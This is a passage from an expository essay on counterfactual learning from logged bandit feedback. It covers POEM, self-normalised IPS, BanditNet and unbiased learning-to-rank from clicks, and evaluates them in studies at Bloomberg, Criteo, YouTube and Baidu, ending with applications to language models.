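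Swaminathan and Joachims also made the Reuters logging policy less and less random. POEM's advantage shrank, and in the end it did no better, but reassuringly no worse, than a policy that always gives the logging policy's most probable answer.

*Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015), the longer journal version, adds an application at Bloomberg, the financial information company. Bloomberg had a system that answered users' questions by picking the best of several candidate answers, or declined to answer if none scored high enough. Labelling more examples by hand was expensive, so the system instead began to draw its answers at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. A dummy candidate represented declining to answer. Users gave each answer a thumbs up or thumbs down.

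In a small pilot study, with about 4,000 training records and about 500 in the validation and test sets, POEM found a policy that improved users' feedback by more than 30% over the existing system, according to an IPS estimate on held-out records. No live test confirmed the gain, and the paper gives no margin of error. With only 500 records, the film log's 95% interval would extend about a third of the estimate in either direction, so the true gain at Bloomberg could have been much smaller or larger than 30%. Training without the variance penalty produced a policy that scored 3.5% worse than the existing system on the same measure.

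### Propensity overfitting

Later in 2015, Swaminathan and Joachims described a flaw in the IPS objective itself in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. Suppose a service has 100 kinds of visitor and 100 items. Each kind of visitor has one right item, which gives a reward of 2, and every other item gives 1. The logging policy picks items uniformly at random, so every propensity is 0.01, and the log holds one visit each from 50 kinds of visitor. A policy that repeats the logged choices has a weight of 100 on every record, so its IPS estimate is at least 100, even though no policy can average more than 2.

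Making the rewards negative doesn't help. Subtracting 2 from each makes the right item worth 0 and the others −1. A policy that avoids every logged choice then has a weight of 0 on every record, so its estimated reward is 0. The best possible policy would also earn 0, so training could select either one.

Swaminathan and Joachims call this *propensity overfitting*. Ordinary overfitting means learning from accidental patterns in the rewards. Here the policy fits itself to the accident of which actions the logging policy happened to draw, and the rewards hardly matter. The algebra is short. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises every policy's true average by $c$, which leaves their order unchanged, but it changes the IPS estimate to

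$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i(r_i+c)=\hat U_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)+c\cdot\frac1n\sum_i w_i.$$

The average weight should be 1, but on a finite log it varies between policies, and a flexible family will include some for which it is far from 1. A large positive $c$ favours policies that repeat the logged actions, while a large negative $c$ favours policies that avoid them.

The original CRM paper dealt with this by shifting the rewards so that the worst possible one is 0. Actions missing from the log then count as worthless, which is cautious but still leaves an incentive to repeat the log. Self-normalised IPS removes the dependence on $c$. It divides by the average weight, so its estimate is a weighted average of recorded rewards and can't lie outside their range. Adding $c$ to the rewards therefore adds exactly $c$ to every policy's estimate. In the first version of the example, the policy that repeats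 the log would score the log's average, typically about 1.01, instead of 100.

Norm-POEM is POEM with this estimator substituted. On TMC, the difference was dramatic:

| TMC dataset | Average weight of the learned policy | Wrong labels per example |
|---|---|---|
| POEM, rewards shifted to be positive | 2.802 | 2.152 |
| POEM, rewards shifted to be negative | 0.000 | 17.305 |
| Norm-POEM, positive | 0.938 | 2.072 |
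| Norm-POEM, negative | 0.941 | 2.079 |

Flipping a coin for each of the 22 labels would get 11 wrong on average, so POEM with negative rewards did much worse than guessing. On Reuters, Norm-POEM reduced the errors from 0.914 to 0.799, a much larger improvement than the variance penalty had brought. The penalty still helped Norm-POEM, whose errors on TMC rose to 3.609 without it.

*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes self-normalisation as having become a standard tool, but favours additive control variates. Self-normalisation divides the estimate by the average weight, whereas an additive control variate subtracts from the estimate a multiple of the difference between the average weight and 1.

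### BanditNet

Dividing by the average weight makes the estimate a ratio of two sums over the whole log. Training a neural network depends on computing gradients from a few records at a time, but gradients computed that way are biased for this ratio. *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke, 2018) presents a way around this problem, called BanditNet.

Their argument starts by supposing that someone knew the average weight of the best policy. The denominator would then be a fixed number, and training would only have to improve the numerator while holding the average weight at that value. The standard method for such constrained problems, a Lagrange multiplier, turns this into minimising

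$$\frac1n\sum_i(\delta_i-\lambda)\,w_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the loss on record $i$, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in the variance penalty.) The expression is a plain sum, so stochastic gradient descent can handle it. Nobody knows the right average weight in advance, but nobody needs to. An engineer trains one network for each of several values of $\lambda$, calculates the self-normalised estimate of each finished network, and keeps the best. The repair for a problem caused by adding constants to the loss is thus to choose the constant carefully.

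With $\lambda=0.9$, a logged right answer contributes −0.9 times its weight and a logged wrong answer contributes +0.1 times its weight, so training mostly raises the probability of the logged right answers. With $\lambda=0$, which is plain IPS, right answers contribute nothing, and a network can reach a perfect score by giving all the logged answers zero probability.

Joachims and his co-authors tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. A hand-written logging policy guessed a class for each picture and was wrong about 49% of the time. The log recorded the guess, its probability and whether it was right. They trained a ResNet20, a widely used image-recognition network, on the log, changing little except the objective and the learning rate. Its error on new pictures fell from 13% to 8.2% as the log grew, and with enough records it matched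 the same network trained on the correct label of every picture. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 1.0 worked well. Plain IPS produced a network worse than the logging policy.

The experiment shows that the objective can train a deep network, but under easier conditions than in most services. There were ten actions, the logging policy's probabilities were known exactly, and a right answer always earned the same feedback. Feedback in a real service is less consistent, since a viewer who would enjoy a film may not finish it that night. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) nonetheless calls the method "particularly influential" and adapts a similar approach to boosting, which builds a policy from many small models.

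### Learning to rank from clicks

When the action is a page of search results, the log has a second gap, because a missing click may mean either that the result was irrelevant or that the user never looked at it. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) treats this much like the film ratings in the previous section, where users chose which films to rate. Here the propensity is the probability that the user examined the result.

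Their *position-based click model* assumes that this probability depends only on the result's rank:

$$P(\text{click on result } i \text{ at rank } k)=p_k\cdot P(\text{click on } i\mid\text{examined}).$$

In the simplest version, users click on a result exactly when they examine it and find it relevant. A good ranking puts relevant results near the top, so Joachims and his co-authors score a ranking by the sum of the ranks of its relevant results, where lower is better. The estimate of that score for a new ranking is

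$$\sum_{i\,\text{clicked}}\frac{\text{rank of } i \text{ in the new ranking}}{p_{\text{rank of } i \text{ when shown}}}.$$

Results without clicks drop out of the sum, so nobody has to work out why the user skipped them. The same query doesn't have to occur twice, which matters for searches of personal files or rare topics. The search engine can also rank deterministically while it collects the clicks, because the randomness comes from variation in how far down the page users look.

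The engine needs a small experiment to estimate the propensities $p_k$. On some randomly chosen searches, it swaps the top result with the result at rank $k$. If results that belong at the top get clicks 30% of the time at rank 1 and 6% of the time at rank 4, then $p_4/p_1$ is 0.2. Ratios are enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores better.

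Swaminathan used a small example in his 2017 slides. The engine shows seven results in the order A to G, with propensities 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. A new ranker would show them in the order F, G, D, C, E, A, B. The user clicks on A, C and G.

| Clicked result | Propensity | Old rank | New rank | Old rank ÷ propensity | New rank ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
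| C | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| G | 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 70 | 20 |
| Sum | | 11 | 12 | 77 | 34 |

The old order does slightly better on the raw sums, but the new one does much better on the weighted sums because of the click on G. Only one user in ten looks as far as rank 7, so one click there stands for about ten users who would have found G relevant. Without that click, the old order would win by 7 to 14. The result doesn't depend much on the exact propensity, since the new order wins whenever G's is below about 0.71. It depends heavily on whether the user meant to click on G, so a real evaluation averages over thousands of searches.

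Accidental clicks do less harm over many searches than this suggests. The ranks of the same seven results add up to 28 in any order. If users are equally likely to click by mistake on any irrelevant result they examine, the mistakes distort both rankings' scores but, on average, leave the better ranking ahead. This no longer holds if people click on top results partly because they trust the search engine's ordering, a bias that the simple model leaves out.

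The training method, Propensity SVM-Rank, learns a linear score for each result. For every click, it adds a penalty whenever another candidate scores close to or above the clicked result, and divides that penalty by the click's propensity. In simulations built from hand-judged Yahoo search data, it approached the quality of a ranker trained on all the judgements as the number of clicks grew. A ranker trained on unweighted clicks did better on very small logs but then stopped improving, because more data doesn't remove the bias in the clicks. Propensities that overstated how often people look at low ranks were tolerable, but understating it could seriously harm the learned ranking.

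Joachims and his co-authors also tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, which Swaminathan's slides identify as arXiv's full-text search. They collected 7,192 clicks over 21 days. For another seven days, they swapped the top result with one at a random rank down to 21, and found that users were about 12% as likely to examine rank 21 as rank 1. They then compared rankers by *interleaving*, which mixes the results of two rankers on one page and counts whose results people click. Propensity SVM-Rank, with 1,000 features, significantly outperformed the engine's existing ranker, whose hand-set weights made it a fairly weak baseline. But the experiment did test the method on real users, which the Bloomberg application did not.

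### Accurate relevance, unequal exposure

All of these methods aim to find the policy with the highest average reward. In his 2022 keynote, *Fair Ranking with Biased Data in Two-Sided Markets*, Joachims distinguished two ways a ranking can be unfair to the people behind the items. The first comes from outside the algorithm, when biased records feed a rich-get-richer cycle, and propensity weighting can help with it. The second remains even when the data is unbiased.

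In an example from the 2021 article by Joachims and colleagues, a news site shows all its visitors the same front-page list. About 51% of them want to read articles from the left-leaning newspaper L and about 49% want articles from the right-leaning newspaper R, and the site has estimated these probabilities almost perfectly. Sorting by relevance puts every L article above every R article, with R's best article in tenth place. If each paper has nine articles and a reader's chance of looking at rank $k$ is $1/k$, L gets 81% of the attention, although its share of interested visitors is only two percentage points larger. Newspaper R has grounds to complain, and its readers may leave the site.

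Putting R's articles first on half of all visits would give the two papers equal exposure and lower the average number of relevant articles a visitor looks at by only about 1%. With a gap of 80% to 20%, the same change would lower that average much more, and equal exposure would be harder to defend. Joachims and his co-authors note that there is no agreed definition of fairness for recommender systems. Algorithms can enforce a chosen trade-off between readers and publishers, but the researchers want social scientists, lawyers and experts in each application to help choose it.

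## How the methods spread and how they perform on real systems

Researchers could learn these methods from papers, software or colleagues as easily as from a tutorial, so the methods' popularity is weak evidence that Joachims's teaching made a difference. Credit given to the tutorials by name by later teachers is better evidence.

### Who credits the tutorials

The spread of the methods is clearest across two tutorials and a summer school. Saito and Joachims described their 2021 RecSys tutorial as a follow-up to a related tutorial at SIGIR 2016. Deffayet and de Rijke then based their material for the European Summer School on Information Retrieval in July 2022, *User Models and Interactive IR*, partly on four works, including Saito and Joachims (2021). They cite it for clipping and normalising the weights, and for the doubly robust estimator.

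Maarten de Rijke had already worked with Joachims, having co-written the Criteo study in 2016 and the BanditNet paper in 2018. In 2019 he taught a SIGIR tutorial on unbiased ranking with Rolf Jagerman and Harrie Oosterhuis. Oosterhuis (2019) adapted slides from it in *Unbiased Learning to Rank*. They use the same sum of ranks and click weighting as Joachims's ranking paper, and credit that paper for the experiment that swaps pairs of results. This influence came from a research paper and spread among people who already worked together. Oosterhuis also added practical advice, such as re-estimating position bias when the page layout changes and A/B testing a new ranker on a few users before giving it to everyone.

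Research papers also cite the tutorials. For example, *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) cites the 2021 tutorial. These citations show that researchers use the tutorials as references, but they may have learned the methods elsewhere.

Joachims and Saito helped found a workshop at RecSys 2022 with Oosterhuis and researchers from Amazon and Criteo. In *CONSEQUENCES* (2022), Jeunen, Joachims and colleagues planned to open the workshop with a tutorial on material too advanced for the main conference, so that newcomers could follow the research talks. They also admitted that theoretical results in the field "often rely on assumptions that do not hold in practice".

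People without access to a company's records can practise on public data. The Criteo release contains over 103 million ad impressions with their propensities, and software that reports the IPS and self-normalised estimates with a margin of error. To save space, Lefortier and colleagues kept only a tenth of the impressions without clicks, so each of those has to count ten times. Anyone who forgets this will calculate a click rate of about 5% for one-product banners instead of the true 0.54%. Open Bandit Pipeline, the Python package from the 2021 tutorial, lets newcomers run and compare the estimators without programming them from scratch.

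### Earlier and parallel work

Several people had taught much of this before 2016. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) describes a test on Microsoft's search engine Bing that checked importance weighting against live results. Bing used score thresholds to decide which ads appeared above the search results. For each page in the test, the system multiplied the thresholds by a random number, which averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. The team collected 22 million pages over five weeks and reweighted them to predict ads, clicks and revenue per page at other threshold settings.

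Over the same weeks, a second, equally large group of page views used thresholds about 18% lower. The predictions for that setting closely matched the measurements. Randomising the thresholds slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. This was a favourable case because only one number varied and the new setting lay well inside the range that the log covered, outside which the uncertainty grew sharply.

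Bottou and his co-authors also split the uncertainty into a part due to chance, which more records would reduce, and a part due to choices the system rarely or never made. To measure the second part, they drop every record whose weight exceeds a ceiling and calculate how much reward the dropped cases could have contributed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is at most 1 minus the average remaining weight. In the earlier film log, where the service never showed film B, the estimate was 0.02 and the average weight was 0.2, so, leaving chance aside, the true value lies between 0.02 and 0.82. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. The service would have to start showing film B.

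The same year, Bottou taught a tutorial on this work at the artificial intelligence conference UAI. His slides, *Computational Advertising & Causality* (Bottou, 2013), use an invented example to show how a system can learn to hide its best ad. Half the searches are for "cheap diamonds" and half for "google". An ad for engagement rings gets clicks on 9% of the diamond searches, more than any other ad, but shares no word with the query. Showing ads at random gives a click rate of 4%. From these data, a predictor whose only input is whether the query and ad share a word estimates 4.5% for ads that do and 3.75% for the rest. The system stops showing the ring ad on diamond searches, and the click rate falls to 3.25%. After retraining on the new data, the predictor seems more accurate because the data no longer include the case it got wrong.

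In February 2015, seventeen months before the Pisa tutorial, Lihong Li taught one at WSDM, a conference with much the same audience. *Offline Evaluation and Optimization for Interactive Systems* (Li, 2015) covers importance sampling, doubly robust estimation and case studies from Microsoft and Yahoo!, according to its abstract. Swaminathan and Joachims credited the existing evaluation estimators to papers by Langford, Li and their co-authors. At ICML in 2017, John Langford and Alekh Agarwal taught a parallel tutorial, "Real-World Interactive Learning". In slides published by Criteo, Langford asks how to evaluate, how to learn and how to explore. In Joachims's batch setting, that last question falls mostly to whoever collected the log. Langford also promoted Microsoft's Decision Service, which handled logging and deployment for customers.

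The problem and the main estimators therefore predated the 2016 tutorial, and search researchers had already been taught both. Judging by its abstract and reading list, the tutorial's contribution was to connect them with information retrieval's older work on incomplete relevance judgements, and to give more weight to training new policies, which Joachims and Swaminathan had researched themselves.

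### Advertising at Criteo

Besides checking the weights, Lefortier and colleagues used the Criteo log to compare training methods. They split about 21 million impressions of one-product banners equally into training, validation and test sets. Every method learned a linear score for each product, so the methods differed mainly in their training objectives. The table gives IPS estimates on the test set.

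| Policy | Estimated click rate | 99% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.447% | ±0.021 |
| Criteo's logging policy | 0.535% | ±0.002 |
| Regression (predicts clicks) | 0.484% | ±0.033 |
| IPS | 0.541% | ±0.025 |
| Doubly robust | 0.574% | ±0.140 |
| POEM | 0.580% | ±0.034 |

POEM's estimated rate is about 8% above the logging policy's, and it is the only estimate that exceeds that rate by more than its margin of error. The doubly robust estimate is too uncertain to rank. Choosing the product predicted most likely to be clicked did worse than the logging policy. This supports Joachims's argument that good recommendation requires more than fitting a model to the logged data, although a more flexible predictor might have done better.

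No users saw the ads that POEM would have chosen. The researchers used IPS both to choose each method's settings on the validation set and to judge the method on the test set, so the comparison is only as trustworthy as IPS is on this log. In the 2026 Meta study, where researchers could check estimates against an A/B test, IPS did little better than guessing, but Meta had no recorded propensities.

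### Recommendations at YouTube

In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) applied off-policy learning to a system that chooses among millions of videos. They cite Joachims's work on unbiased ranking and say they take "a similar perspective". This is good evidence that his research influenced a large company, but it doesn't show that the tutorials did.

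Their starting point was REINFORCE, a training method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. On old records, it also reinforces whatever the logging policy happened to show often. They therefore multiply each update by an importance weight:

$$\frac{\pi(a_t|x_t)}{\hat\pi_0(a_t|x_t)}\,R_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t|x_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the user's total reward from that recommendation onwards, with later rewards counting for less, and the gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which to adjust the network.

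The hat on $\hat\pi_0$ marks an estimate, which YouTube's team needed because they couldn't log the propensities. Many different systems had supplied the recommendations, some outside the team's control and some with no randomness. The team trained part of the network to predict which video this mixture of systems would show. If two systems always make different choices for the same user, the mixture behaves as if it were choosing at random. Treating it as random works only if, after accounting for the information the network has about a user, which system served her is unrelated to how she would respond.

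*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation by Chen and colleagues that shows the effect of the weight. The simulation has ten items with rewards from 1 to 10, and the logging policy shows the worst item most often and the best item least, for an average reward of 4. Without the weight, the learner arrives at a policy that favours the middling items and earns 5.5, whereas with the weight it finds the best item and earns 10.

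The team also adapted the weight for pages that show several videos. A video needs to appear only once on a page, so raising its probability has little benefit once it is already very likely to appear. In a second simulation, one item was worth 10, another 9 and the rest 1. The ordinary correction put almost all the probability on the best item, while the version for two recommendations split it roughly 60 to 40 between the best two.

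In live experiments on YouTube, Chen and colleagues found that the adapted version gave significantly better recommendations than the ordinary correction. This is stronger evidence than Criteo's, because real users responded to the new policy. According to the survey, the successive gains can't be added together because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. The experiments tested whether the training helped, but not whether an offline estimate would have predicted the size of the improvement.

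The YouTube method keeps its weights manageable by correcting only for the current recommendation and ignoring how the old and new policies differ afterwards. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, also correct for some of the later steps. They limit how many because the ratios multiply, so five steps with a ratio of 2 each give a weight of 32. On Yambda-5B, a public dataset of music listening, they report that correcting for several steps gave a higher expected reward than correcting for one. Their system also beat models trained to predict either the next track or the next track a listener would respond well to. These results are offline estimates that depend on an estimated logging policy and a learned model of listeners, so they are still weaker evidence than YouTube's live results.

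### Search results at Baidu

The least encouraging results come from web search. In 2022, the Chinese search company Baidu released data from 1.2 billion search sessions, along with expert relevance ratings for about 7,000 other queries. The researchers who released it found that four methods of correcting for position bias did no better overall than ignoring it. Teams in later competitions got much better rankings, but the winners didn't show how much of the improvement came from the correction.

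Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) tried to settle this in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*. They removed placeholder results, which made up over 20% of the data, and trained rankers on about 1.8 million sessions. For each training objective, they compared a version that used raw clicks with versions that corrected for position. They scored the rankings by discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the experts' ratings of the first ten results and gives less weight to lower positions. The table shows averages over five runs, using text features from a language model they trained.

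| Training objective | Clicks at face value | Corrected for position |
|---|---|---|
| Predict each click separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 (three methods) |
| Compare all results on a page | 7.84 | 7.89 (both methods) |
| LambdaRank, which stresses the most important pairs | 8.23 | 8.22 |

Random ordering scored 6.69. Changing the training objective added up to 0.69 points, while correcting for position added at most 0.11. Plain inverse propensity scoring (IPS) made results with the first objective significantly worse. BM25, a standard formula that matches words in the query to words in the page, scored 9.54 without training on clicks.

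Correcting for position bias made click predictions more accurate, but the better predictions didn't lead to rankings that the experts preferred. A lack of position bias among Baidu's users doesn't explain this, because four ways of estimating the bias all found that it was strong.

Hager and colleagues suggest several reasons. The experts rated documents from the top 1,000 candidates, while users could click only on the top ten, so the rankers were tested on many pages unlike any they had trained on. Experts and users may also want different things. Hager and colleagues stress that their findings apply only to this dataset, not to the whole field. Judging the methods by expert ratings seems to me the most important limitation, since a method designed to recover what users find relevant could succeed and still disagree with the experts. Joachims's own live test on a search engine for scientific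 articles relied on users rather than experts, but its baseline was weak. Neither study establishes how much the correction would help users of a modern web search engine.

*Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (de Haan and Hager, 2024), a follow-up study presented at the CONSEQUENCES workshop, tested another explanation. Baidu's existing ranker already puts good pages near the top, so a model may fail to separate the effect of a high position from the effect of relevance. The study tried two published remedies. An ordinary correction scored 7.62, a small but significant gain over the 7.46 from using the clicks uncorrected. The remedies scored 7.49 and 7.43, which removed most or all of that gain. A ranker trained on a much smaller set of expert ratings scored far higher, at 10.95, although it had the advantage of learning from the same kind of ratings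 that the test used.

Newer work has raised the scores but not reversed the finding. *RewardRank* (2025), which is trained on whether a user clicked anything on the page, reports 8.42 on Baidu's real clicks, higher than the uncorrected LambdaRank's 8.23 but lower than BM25. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) estimates click propensities for each query and includes an uncorrected ranker among its baselines. According to *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026), practitioners still find it hard to tell whether a correction has worked.

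### Language models

A system that generates text fits the same framework. The context is the user's request, the action is the text, and the reward is the user's response. Language models choose words with known probabilities, so an operator can log exact propensities. But the number of possible texts is a problem. If a new model gives each of 100 words a probability just 10% higher than the old model did, the importance weight of the whole text is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000.

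*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025), which Saito co-wrote, makes the problem smaller by choosing the prompt, or the instructions the model receives, without changing the model itself. Its benchmark with a full language model uses a simulator instead of real users to score the generated sentences.

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, which Joachims co-wrote for ICML 2024, draws on his older idea of treating a user's choice as a comparison rather than a label. When someone edits a model's draft, the method assumes only that the edited version is better than the draft, not that it is ideal.

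Hager and colleagues tested click corrections in the training of a language model itself. They trained six versions of BERT to score search results, using clicks from Baidu. The best version compared all the results on a page and used uncorrected clicks, scoring 8.48. Adding IPS lowered this to 7.45, and another correction lowered it to 7.80. When the model predicted each click separately, one correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46 and IPS lowered it to 6.30. Training took so much computation that they used standard settings throughout, so poor tuning may explain some of the drops.

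Recommendation research has also borrowed from work on language models, which can give better answers when they generate several candidates and a second model picks the best. Matveev and colleagues applied this to music by simulating how a listener would respond to different recommendations and choosing the one with the highest predicted long-term reward. More simulation raised the predicted reward, but the prediction came from the same kind of model that guided the choice, so part of the gain may come from choosing recommendations whose reward the model overestimated.
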